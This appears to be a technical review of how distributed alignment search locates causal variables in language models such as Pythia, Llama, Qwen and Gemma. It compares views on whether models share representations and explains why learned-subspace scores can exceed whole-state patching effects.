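# Consistency of causal variables found by subspace search across language model families, sizes and training checkpoints

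## How a causal variable is located in a subspace of a language model

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding where a neural network represents a quantity that it uses to produce its answers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. In language models, which predict the next word of a text, researchers use DAS to look for a causal variable. This is a quantity in a simple account of a task, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, that should control the model's answer. A successful search finds a subspace, a small set of directions within the model's internal state. Copying the state along those directions from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another changes the answer as the simple account predicts. Researchers have since run DAS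 on models of many sizes from many developers, which raises the question of whether separately trained models represent the same variables, at similar depths and in similarly few directions.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward component (the MLP), which transforms each position separately. Each component takes the current vector at a position as input and adds its output to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and it has the same width at every layer, for example 2,048 numbers in the one-billion-parameter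 model of the Pythia suite. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Each combination of layer and token position has one state, a vector that an experimenter can record or overwrite. Pythia 1B has 16 layers, so a five-token prompt has 80 states. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of search methods on English grammar, explains that the residual stream is the place to search because information from the input can affect the output only if it is present there, at some position, in every layer.

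### Swapping one direction between two sentences

The experiments use pairs of inputs that differ in the variable and in as little else as possible. A typical pair from Arora and colleagues is "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". "Senators" is plural in both, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "are" both times.

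One sentence of the pair is the base input and the other is the source. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the model on both, then runs it on the base again while replacing part of one state with the value from the source run. If the replaced part carries the number of the subject, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "are". This test is stricter than training a classifier to read the number from the state, because a classifier can succeed using information that the later layers never use.

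Swapping single neurons, or single coordinates of the vector, is the simplest method, but it can miss a variable that the network holds along a direction matching no single neuron. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each coded as 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's first input should change the answer from false to true. Copying the first neuron instead gives an output of −0.26, which counts as false because it is not above zero. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees, copying the first coordinate and then reversing that rotation gives 0.08, which counts as true.

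For one direction, the swap takes a single line. Write h_b and h_s for the states of the base and source runs at the chosen location, and a for a direction of length 1:

new state = h_b + a(a·(h_s − h_b))

The dot product a·(h_s − h_b) measures how far apart the two states lie along a, and the formula moves the base state along a by that distance. Suppose a state had only three numbers, with h_b = (1, 0, 2), h_s = (3, 4, 2) and a = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The difference between the states is (2, 4, 0), and its dot product with a is 1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4. Adding 4.4 times a to the base state gives (3.64, 3.52, 2). The new state has the source's value of 5 along a, where the base had 0.6. It keeps the base's value of 0.8 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), where the source has 0.

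A variable may need more than one direction. The general form uses a matrix P whose k columns are directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another:

new state = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The number k is the rank of the swap. The product PPᵀ depends only on the subspace that the columns of P span, so two searches that return different columns may still have found the same subspace.

### Training the subspace

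The formulas do not specify the directions, so DAS finds them by gradient descent. The experimenter starts from a random subspace, performs the swap on a few training pairs and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the source answer after the swap. If a swap raises the probability of "are" from 0.1 to 0.6, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.51. Each training step adjusts the subspace to lower the loss. The model's weights stay fixed, so a rank-one search in Pythia 1B changes only the 2,048 numbers that make up the direction a.

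This kind of search needs little training. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) follow the settings of *CausalGym* and train each direction for 100 steps on four pairs at a time. They train only on sentences that the model already completes correctly, and they score the result on 100 pairs held out from training. The held-out pairs matter because a direction fitted to a few hundred sentences may work only on those sentences.

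The experimenter still has to choose the location and the rank by hand. Arora and colleagues fix the rank at one, reasoning that a variable with two values should need only one direction. Other researchers try several ranks, or use a variant of DAS that learns the rank with masks, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes.

### Two measures and a baseline without training

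The log odds-ratio measures how far a swap moves the output from the base answer toward the source answer, and it is 0 if the swap has no effect. To compute it, Arora and colleagues divide the probability of the base answer by that of the source answer before the swap, multiply by the inverse ratio after the swap, and take the logarithm. Suppose the base answer "is" and the source answer "are" have probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 before the swap and 0.2 and 0.6 after it. The two ratios are 8 and 3, so the log odds-ratio is log(8 × 3), or about 3.2.

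Some papers compute a variant of this quantity. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) study words such as "any" that need a negation or a question earlier in the sentence. Whether "any" is grammatical does not depend on which other word could have replaced it, so they measure how the probability of "any" changes between the two inputs instead of comparing two answers on one input.

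Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the swap produces the output that the causal variable predicts. The pair above counts as a success because "are" becomes more probable than "is". If the swap had left "is" at 0.40 and "are" at 0.35, the pair would count as a failure, although its log odds-ratio would still be log 7, about 1.9. Accuracy measures only whether the answer flips. It suits variables with many possible values and makes it easy to compare results across tasks with different answers, but once nearly every pair flips, it can't distinguish a strong swap from a barely sufficient one.

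Both measures also apply to whole-state patching, commonly called activation patching, which replaces the entire state at a location with the state from the source run. In the formula above, k then equals the full width of the model, and there is nothing to train. Kumon and Yanaka rely on it because a method without training cannot overfit. Patching one position usually transfers only part of what distinguishes the two sentences. If the sentences have equal length, patching every position of a layer at once makes the rest of the computation identical to the source run, and the resulting change in the output is the total effect of the input. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use whole-state patching as the reference for every learned subspace, because the DAS training objective can inflate the scores.

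### From single swaps to a map

Each trained subspace applies to one layer and one region of the sentence, so researchers repeat the search at every layer and region to find where a model represents a variable. For "The author near the senators" in Pythia 1B, five words and 16 layers require 80 separate searches, each with its own direction and score. Arranging the scores in a grid gives a map of the variable across layers and words. Some words span several tokens, and the two sentences of a pair may differ in length, so Arora and colleagues align the sentences at the last token of each region.

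The variable has the most influence at the layer with the highest score. Models differ in their number of layers, so comparing them requires relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total. The eighth layer, usually called layer 7 because papers tend to count from 0, is halfway up Pythia 1B but only a quarter of the way up a model with 32 layers.

The positions with high scores shift to later words in the sentence as the layers progress. Boguraev and colleagues find high scores at the early words in the early layers, at middle words in the middle layers and at the final word in the late layers. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which allows "any" as the next word, Arora and colleagues find that the negation moves to "that" in the early layers of Pythia 1B, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in later ones.

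Researchers also condense the grid into a single number for the map's strength, but they do so in different ways. Arora and colleagues take the best region at each layer and average over the layers. Boguraev and colleagues take the best layer at each position. The two numbers are not interchangeable, even for the same model and task, because the first is high when the variable is easy to find across layers, while the second can be high because of one layer. If the experimenter repeats the search at several ranks, the smallest rank that still gives a high score estimates how many dimensions the variable takes up.

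### The models and what each comparison holds fixed

Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a set of models that the research group EleutherAI built to study how models change with size and training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained eight sizes of model on the same public text in the same order. Later work also uses smaller versions with 14 and 31 million parameters.

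| Pythia model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 |

Each model processed about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps of roughly 2.1 million tokens. Biderman and colleagues published 154 checkpoints per model, which are copies saved during training. They cover the untrained model, ten points within the first 512 steps and then every thousandth step. A researcher can therefore repeat a search at different points in one model's training, with the same architecture and starting weights. Biderman and colleagues also trained a second copy of the suite on the same text with near-duplicates removed.

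Pythia models of different sizes are trained on the same data, but they usually differ in both depth and width. The 1B model, for example, is wider than the 410M model but has fewer layers. The 2.8B and 6.9B models allow a more controlled comparison because, as Kumon and Yanaka point out, their architectures differ only in width.

Comparisons across families hold much less fixed. OpenAI's GPT-2 comes in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Biderman and colleagues count one public checkpoint for each. Llama comes from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba and Gemma from Google. These families differ from Pythia in training text, how they split words into tokens, architectural details and length of training. If a variable sits at a different depth in Llama than in Pythia, any of these differences might be the cause. Agreement is easier to interpret because it holds despite all of them.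 Still, the families are not fully independent samples, because they are all transformers trained in large part on English text. The widest comparison, by Tanyel and Ayvaz, covers fourteen models from six families, including the small SmolLM2 models, with sizes from 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

Researchers can also keep the architecture and change the training text. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) studies a model that has the smallest GPT-2's architecture but was trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by age 12. The model's developers also released checkpoints.

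### Why raw directions do not match across models

Directions for subject number from two models cannot be compared number by number. If the models have different widths, a list of 512 numbers has no natural match in a list of 4,096. The comparison also fails for models of the same width, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. One can rotate the whole stream and build the opposite rotation into those matrices, and the model will compute the same function with different internal numbers. Elhage and colleagues did this to a model with 200 million parameters, and its loss barely changed. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the outputs of such a rotated copy are identical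 to those of the original.

In the three-number example, rotating the first two axes by 90 degrees turns every state (x, y, z) into (−y, x, z). The base state becomes (0, 1, 2), the source state becomes (−4, 3, 2), and the direction that carries the variable becomes (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Swapping along this direction gives (−3.52, 3.64, 2), which is the earlier result in the new coordinates. But the new direction is perpendicular to the old one, so their cosine, the usual measure of similarity between directions, is 0. Swapping along the old direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the rotated copy would leave the variable unchanged.

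Separately trained models seem to differ largely by a rotation of their internal states. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random seeds, using sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into many candidate features. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's states less accurately than guessing the average state every time. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models, the reconstruction was almost as good as on the original model. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The models are very small, and the study tested autoencoder features rather than DAS subspaces, but such a rotation is an obstacle to reusing any residual-stream direction in another model.

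In practice, the axes are not perfectly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues found that a few coordinates take on extreme values in trained models, and they tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. But this gives no reason to expect coordinate 300 to mean the same thing in two models. Researchers therefore compare models on properties that a rotation leaves unchanged (the layer, the route, the rank and the effect of a swap), or they first fit a map from one model's states to the other's.

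## Three views on whether models share the same variables

Suppose that a rank-one swap changes "is" to "are" in both Pythia 1B and a Llama model. Researchers who conclude that the two models share a variable for subject number could mean several things:

- a swap changes the answer as predicted in both models (the same function);
- the swap works best at the same relative depth;
- the variable needs a swap of the same rank;
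- it moves through the same words of the sentence in the same order (the same route);
- it appears at the same point in training (the same time of emergence);
- a subspace learned in one model also works in the other, once someone has translated its coordinates (an exchangeable subspace).

Two models can share variables in some of these senses but not in others. The strictest sense requires an exchangeable subspace, and the weakest requires only a shared function.

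### When a finding about one model applies to others

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025) proposes a similar list for mechanisms in general in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. He writes that mechanisms in two models can correspond in their function, their position, when they develop, how they relate to other components, and their geometric configuration. Rank and exchangeable subspaces fit best under configuration. Trott considers only the same function strictly necessary for two mechanisms to be the same, since different systems often perform the same computation in different ways, but he thinks agreement on the other four makes it more plausible that they are.

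The framework also addresses which models a finding is meant to cover. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Any study examines a few instances, and the public ones are not a representative sample, because developers release models for their own research or commercial reasons. Some findings cannot carry over from one model to another. An attention component consists of several heads, each of which draws information from its own set of earlier tokens. Although layers have a meaningful order, Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 2 to do the same job in two models.

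Trott tested the framework on "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token. The test covered four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each using a different random seed. At 16 checkpoints, Trott measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token in ten English stories. Strong 1-back heads appeared around step 1,000 in all four sizes, after about 2 billion tokens. The growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

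The layer in which the heads formed was less consistent. In the 14M model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run, and across sizes Trott found only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. The models share a design and a training text, which favors agreement. The test recorded only where the heads attend and involved no intervention, so it does not establish what they contribute to the output.

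Whether two models agree also depends on how the experimenter defines the variable. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on the model's internal state could predict whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they predicted whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" instead. Someone who tested only for color would have concluded that the model lacked a linear representation of the board.

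Anyone comparing models must also choose which changes of coordinates to treat as mere redescription. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which properties each change preserves. Any invertible linear transformation preserves the dimension of a subspace. Rotation and uniform scaling also preserve the angles between directions, but stretching some axes more than others does not. A DAS swap depends on angles because it leaves the part of the state perpendicular to the subspace unchanged, and uneven stretching alters which directions are perpendicular.

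### The convergence view

On this view, separately trained models learn the same variables and represent each in a few dimensions. The idea predates current language models. Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked in *Convergent Learning* (2015) whether networks learn features that match one by one, or groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues generalized the idea into a claim they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's state, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

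Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, but described this evidence as anecdotal. They wrote that a proper demonstration would show that the same features form in many models, not just correlated ones such as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs, and then that the same weights connect those features. Researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features if universality held in its strongest form, but would have to study a handful of important models one at a time if it mostly failed. Olah and colleagues also allowed for a mixture, in which only some lessons transfer between models.

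*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons to expect this. Each added task leaves fewer representations that can support all the tasks. Larger models can come closer to the best solution, so they are more likely to reach the same one. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which rules out many complicated alternatives. Applied to grammar, the argument would be that every model that predicts English well must match verbs to subjects, and that a dedicated direction for grammatical number is a simple way to do it.

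To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues took the nearest neighbors of each input in one model and counted how many were also its nearest neighbors in another. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. But this agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they did not determine whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

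The platonic hypothesis concerns how a model arranges its inputs relative to one another, and does not imply how many dimensions a variable such as subject number takes up. The convergence view's claim that a variable takes up few dimensions comes from the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, as Lee and colleagues describe it, every feature that a network uses is a direction in its state, while in the weak form only some features are. One counterexample to the strong form is that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Supporters of the convergence view can accept this, because two dimensions is still few. The linear subspace hypothesis, a version closer to DAS, holds that all of a model's information about a concept lies in one linear subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) examines this hypothesis for grammatical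 number.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem. Under specific conditions, if several models have the same output distribution, a linear property holds in all of them or in none. Models from different families only approximate one another's predictions, so the theorem gives a reason to expect agreement but doesn't guarantee it.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, combine the platonic and linear hypotheses. They propose that models share a record of which attributes each object has, and that each model represents an object by adding up one direction for each of its attributes, using directions that differ from model to model. In support, they found that sparse features extracted with autoencoders were often more alike across models than the original states. This is probably the most defensible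 form of the convergence view, since it is compatible with the rotations that McCann found between separately trained Pythia models.

### The shared-function view

Other researchers expect models to share functions or algorithms, but expect the location, components and timing to vary. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, call this weak universality, in which similarly trained models follow common principles but implement them in partly arbitrary features and circuits. They contrast it with strong universality, in which the models learn the same features and circuits.

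Chughtai and colleagues tested the distinction on tasks simple enough for them to work out the whole algorithm. One was addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. A network can solve it by turning each number a into a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k. Combining the rotations for a and b gives the rotation for a + b. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is correct. Any k from 1 to 56 works equally well.

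The same algorithm extends to other mathematical groups, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and gets the answer from the product. Reorderings can be written as matrices in several basic ways, known as irreducible representations, and a network can use one or more of them.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds each, and all of the networks used this algorithm. They differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Across 50 runs on the reordering task, most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. They generally first learned a representation that consists of a single number recording whether the reordering is even or odd, but the order of the others varied.

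Two networks can run the same algorithm perfectly and still need different numbers of dimensions for it, because they may use different representations. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the table that encodes each input had rank 17 out of a possible 120. The even-or-odd number took up one dimension, and a representation by four-by-four matrices took up the other 16. A network that also used a representation by five-by-five matrices would need another 25.

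It is unclear how far this extends to language models, because these were small networks that each learned one task with many equally good solutions. Huh and colleagues would expect such arbitrary choices to become rarer as a model has to solve more tasks with the same state. Trott found that the layer of the 1-back heads varied between runs, which supports the shared-function view, but that the timing was very regular, which counts against it. Supporters can also cite studies that follow circuits through training and across model sizes.

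### The artifact view

The remaining possibility is that much of the apparent agreement comes from the search method. DAS trains a subspace to change the answer, and in some places a search of this kind cannot fail. After the last layer, a model scores each possible next word by the dot product of its final state with a vector for that word. Take the direction that points from the vector for "is" to the vector for "are". If the model completes both sentences correctly, the base state lies on the "is" side along this direction and the source state lies on the "are" side. Swapping along it flips the answer every time. (Models rescale the final state before scoring the words, but this does not change which of the two wins.)

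So at the end of the network, one dimension is enough in every model that can do the task, however the model arrives at its answer. A perfect score there in models from six families would not show whether they share a variable. Critics of learned subspaces argue that DAS can also succeed too easily in earlier layers, where it may find a direction that pushes later layers toward the desired answer but plays little part in the model's normal computation. A search in a wide model adjusts thousands of parameters, and the experimenter usually repeats it at many locations and reports the best result. If most searches succeed, models will appear to share variables even if they don't.

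Research on the platonic hypothesis has run into a similar problem with similarity scores rather than trained subspaces. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify model width and depth as two sources of inflated scores. For many common measures, the score that two unrelated sets of states reach by chance grows roughly with the width of the models divided by the number of inputs. Depth inflates scores because researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the highest score, which means 36 comparisons for two 6-layer models and 1,024 for two 32-layer models. Larger models can therefore look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

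To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched between the two models, then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. They counted only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled scores. For measures that compare overall geometry, the trend toward greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared, so the method had produced part of the agreement. A weaker form of convergence, agreement on nearest neighbors, remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this agreement extends beyond close neighbors. Models also converge on which inputs are linked in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the data, but they agree much less on the lengths of the links.

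Exchanging subspaces between models carries a related risk. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues that a measure ignoring all invertible linear transformations generally cannot distinguish two sets of states when the states are at least as wide as the number of inputs. With 1,000 sentences and a width of 4,096, a flexible enough map could therefore match almost any set of states to any other. A successful exchange is weak evidence of shared variables unless the map also works on inputs not used to fit it.

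### Where the views disagree

The views are partly compatible. Every capable model might encode subject number in a single direction, as the convergence view holds, with the depth of that direction depending on the architecture, as the shared-function view allows. The published scores might also overstate how well that direction carries the variable.

The three views lead to different expectations on five points. Most of the research behind them is not about DAS, so the entries below state what each view implies for DAS. A control task here has arbitrary answers, so the model has no variable for DAS to find.

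| | Convergence view | Shared-function view | Artifact view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability of scores | Similar effects in all capable models once the scores are on a common scale, and low scores on control tasks | Swaps beat control tasks in all capable models, but by amounts that depend on how each model distributes the work | Scores rise with the freedom of the search, and control tasks score nearly as high |
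| Layers | The same relative depth across families, especially in stronger models | The same order of steps, at depths that vary with architecture and seed | The best layer reflects where a swap can most easily move the output, and changes with the search settings |
| Rank | The same small number, whatever the width of the model | Varies between models and seeds, and need not be small | One dimension appears sufficient almost everywhere, even for arbitrary answers |
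| Timing | The same variables emerge in the same order, and models become more alike with training | Timing and order vary between runs and sizes | Searches succeed before the model can do the task |
| Transfer | A subspace works in another model after one general-purpose map between their states | A subspace works on new sentences in its own model, but often not in another model | A subspace fails on new kinds of sentences even in its own model, or transfers only through a very flexible map |

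Some results would fit more than one view. If rank-one swaps succeeded in every model, as both the convergence view and the artifact view predict, only a control task could separate the two. A subspace that failed to transfer between models would fit both the shared-function view and the artifact view, which differ on whether the subspace should work on new sentences within the same model. Comparisons of layers, rank and timing also depend on swap scores, because researchers use those scores to decide where a variable is, how many dimensions it has and when it emerges in training.

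## Whether effect sizes can be compared between models

Two studies are most relevant to whether a given swap score means the same thing in different models. Arora and colleagues applied the same search method to nine sizes of Pythia, and Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned swaps with whole-state patching in fourteen models.

### Scores and selectivity across sizes of Pythia

*CausalGym* was the first systematic comparison of DAS across model sizes. Its 29 tasks cover agreement, words such as "any" that need a negation, and sentences such as "I know what the uncle grabbed", where a question word leaves a gap later in the sentence. Arora and colleagues ran rank-one searches for every task in models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each direction on 400 pairs and scored it on 100 new pairs.

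The average DAS score rose from 3.94 in the 14M model to 10.74 in the 1B model and was 9.95 in the 6.9B model. In terms of odds, a typical swap favored the source answer by a factor of about 50 in the smallest model and tens of thousands in the 1B model.

Part of such a score may come from the search itself, because DAS is the only method in the benchmark that trains on the model's outputs. To measure this, Arora and colleagues repeated the searches on control tasks, which keep the sentences but replace the two answers with unrelated words. For example, the expected word after "John walked because" changed from "he" to "dog", and after "Jane walked because" from "she" to "give". A name's gender does not predict these words, so a high control score shows that DAS can create a connection that the model did not have. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

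| Pythia model | Task accuracy | DAS score | DAS selectivity | Whole-state score | Whole-state selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 62% | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.40 | 1.58 |
| 31M | 74% | 5.82 | 2.75 | 2.44 | 2.63 |
| 70M | 77% | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.81 | 2.77 |
| 160M | 82% | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.17 | 3.36 |
| 410M | 86% | 10.24 | 3.96 | 4.16 | 4.45 |
| 1B | 86% | 10.74 | 3.34 | 4.23 | 4.29 |
| 1.4B | 88% | 9.58 | 2.99 | 4.11 | 4.40 |
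| 2.8B | 88% | 8.88 | 2.57 | 4.38 | 4.67 |
| 6.9B | 89% | 9.95 | 2.48 | 4.20 | 4.36 |

(Selectivity can exceed the score, because a swap sometimes moves the control words in the wrong direction.)

The selectivity of DAS peaks at 3.96 in the 410M model and falls to 2.48 in the 6.9B model. The largest model therefore represents these variables much less strongly than the 410M model if judged by selectivity, though about as strongly if judged by the raw score. The measures differ because the control scores also grew. At each layer, selectivity uses the region of the sentence where the real and control tasks differ most, so subtracting it from the raw score gives a lower bound on the control score in the region where DAS did best on the real task. This bound is 2.1 in the 14M model, 6.3 in the 410M model and 7.5 in the 6.9B model. In the largest model, DAS could thus produce at least three quarters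 of its effect with "dog" and "give" as the answers. A likely reason is that the search has more freedom in larger models, since a direction consists of 128 adjustable numbers in the 14M model and 4,096 in the 6.9B model.

Whole-state patching has no parameters to fit, and its score rises with model size up to 410M and then stays nearly flat. The ratio of the average DAS score to the average whole-state score is between 2.0 and 2.8 at every size and shows no upward trend. Much of the growth in DAS scores up to 410M therefore probably reflects models getting better at the tasks rather than encoding the variables more cleanly.

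The choice of measure also changes which variable looks strongest within one model. In the 6.9B model, DAS scores 14.01 on a task in which "ever" needs a negation and 4.93 on sentences like "The author near the senators". The order reverses for selectivity, which is 0.73 on the first task and 3.58 on the second.

A nonzero DAS score is not by itself evidence that a model has the variable, because DAS can score high even when the model cannot do the task. In one task, the gap is several clauses away from its question word, and the 160M model gets it right 50% of the time, which is chance. Whole-state patching has almost no effect there (0.02), but DAS scores 4.33. When Arora and colleagues ran searches on checkpoints of Pythia 1B, DAS had an effect even in the untrained model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues had reported the same in 2023 for a variant of DAS.

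### How part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole

The DAS scores in the table are at least twice the whole-state scores, although one would expect a single direction to have at most the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a first-order approximation, which assumes that the output changes in proportion to the state.

Write Δ = h_s − h_b for the difference between the two states. The gradient w gives the change in the log odds of the source answer over the base answer for a unit step along each axis. To first order:

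effect of the whole state = w·Δ

effect of a swap along a = (w·a)(a·Δ)

For example, if a state consists of two numbers, with w = (1, 1) and Δ = (2, −1), replacing the whole state changes the output by 2 − 1 = 1. Replacing only the first number changes it by 2, and replacing only the second changes it by −1. These two changes add up to the change from replacing the whole state, and the same holds for any set of perpendicular directions that span the state. Replacing a part can therefore have a larger effect than replacing the whole only if replacing the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

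The best single direction is about (0.99, 0.16), halfway between the directions of w and Δ. Its effect is 1.15 × 1.81, or about 2.08, and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −1.08. Swapping along the best direction moves the state by (1.79, 0.29). This raises the second number, which is lower in the source run than in the base run, so part of the effect comes from a movement that the change of input did not cause. A swap along Δ copies exactly the change that the input caused and has an effect of 1. The larger effect therefore doesn't mean that DAS has isolated the variable more cleanly.

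For one pair, the largest possible effect is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), where the bars stand for length. Over many pairs, Tanyel and Ayvaz average the matrices ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) into a matrix M. The average effect of a swap along a is then aᵀMa, and the largest possible average effect is the largest eigenvalue of M. The average effect of patching the whole state is the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the example, M has the rows (2, 0.5) and (0.5, −1), and its eigenvalues are about 2.08 and −1.08. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved these first-order results and checked the proofs in the Lean proof assistant.

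The training loss determines where in this range DAS ends up. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the target word has a probability of 1, so training keeps favoring larger effects. Suppose a model assigns "are" a probability of 0.6 when given the actual source sentence, which gives a loss of 0.51. A swap that raises the probability to 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.05, so training favors that swap even though it makes the model more confident than the source sentence does.

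### Fourteen models at the last state

The cleanest test is at the last position after the last layer, where patching the whole state has exactly the total effect of the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured 90 tasks at this location, which gave 1,168 usable combinations of task and model. The effect of DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of them. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect.

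They then trained DAS again on the same models and sentences, from the same random directions, but changed the loss to penalize the squared difference between DAS's effect on each pair and that pair's total effect. The resulting effects were a median of 3.0% away from the total effect. This is strong evidence that the excess comes mostly from the original loss.

An alternative explanation for the excess is that the pairs differ in more than the variable. In some number-agreement pairs the noun changes as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister", and this second difference could reduce the effect of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations. Testing on held-out pairs does not remove the excess either, since a push that works on every training sentence usually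 works on similar new ones.

For tasks with two possible answers, the predicted largest effect of any direction is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the total effect, where θ is the angle between the average change of the state and the direction along which the model reads off its answer. In the two-number example, θ is about 72 degrees, which gives a factor of 2.08. The median angle in the real models was 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3. In the thirteen models other than Gemma-2, the formula's median error was between 2.1% and 5.6%. A higher DAS score in one model may therefore mean only that its angle is closer to 90 degrees.

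The excess also grows with model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared three sizes each of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama. From the smallest to the largest, the ratio of the DAS effect to the total effect grew by a median per task of 16% in Pythia, 18% in Qwen2.5 and 29% in Llama. The largest effect any direction could have grew more, by 24%, 30% and 41%. The predicted maximum, computed before any training, also grew, so the trend comes from the networks rather than from the search working better in large models.

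This trend is uneven. On factual tasks, such as naming a city's continent, the DAS multiple did not grow in Qwen2.5 or Llama. The small Qwen2.5 and Llama models use the same weights to read in words and to score output words, while the largest ones do not, so size is not the only difference between them. The published Pythia scores, which average over all layers, show no such growth relative to whole-state patching. Even so, a 20% increase in DAS effects from a small model to a large one is weak evidence of a stronger variable, since the geometry alone could produce it.

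Raw scores can also be similar when the models differ. On eight of Kumon and Yanaka's constructions with "ever", DAS had an effect of 7.6 to 8.1 in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The total effect, which comes from changing the input itself, was 5.1 to 5.8 in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama models but 8.7 in Gemma-2-9B. DAS therefore had a larger effect than changing the input in the first three models and a smaller one in Gemma.

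Two features of Gemma-2 further complicate comparisons between families. The model limits its final word scores to between −30 and 30, which distorts large effects. In 47 of 71 tasks, the best direction had a larger effect than the first-order theory allows, but this happened in none of them once Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit. Gemma-2 also needs a marker at the start of every text. One task is to predict the name that follows "When Mary and John went to the school, John gave a phone to". On published templates of this kind, Gemma-2 gave the wrong name without the marker, and the total effect was about −15. With the marker, the total effect was between 10.7 and 12.9. Anyone who compared the families using the same unmarked text would have concluded that Gemma-2 lacks the variable.

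### Earlier layers, where whole-state patching may have no effect

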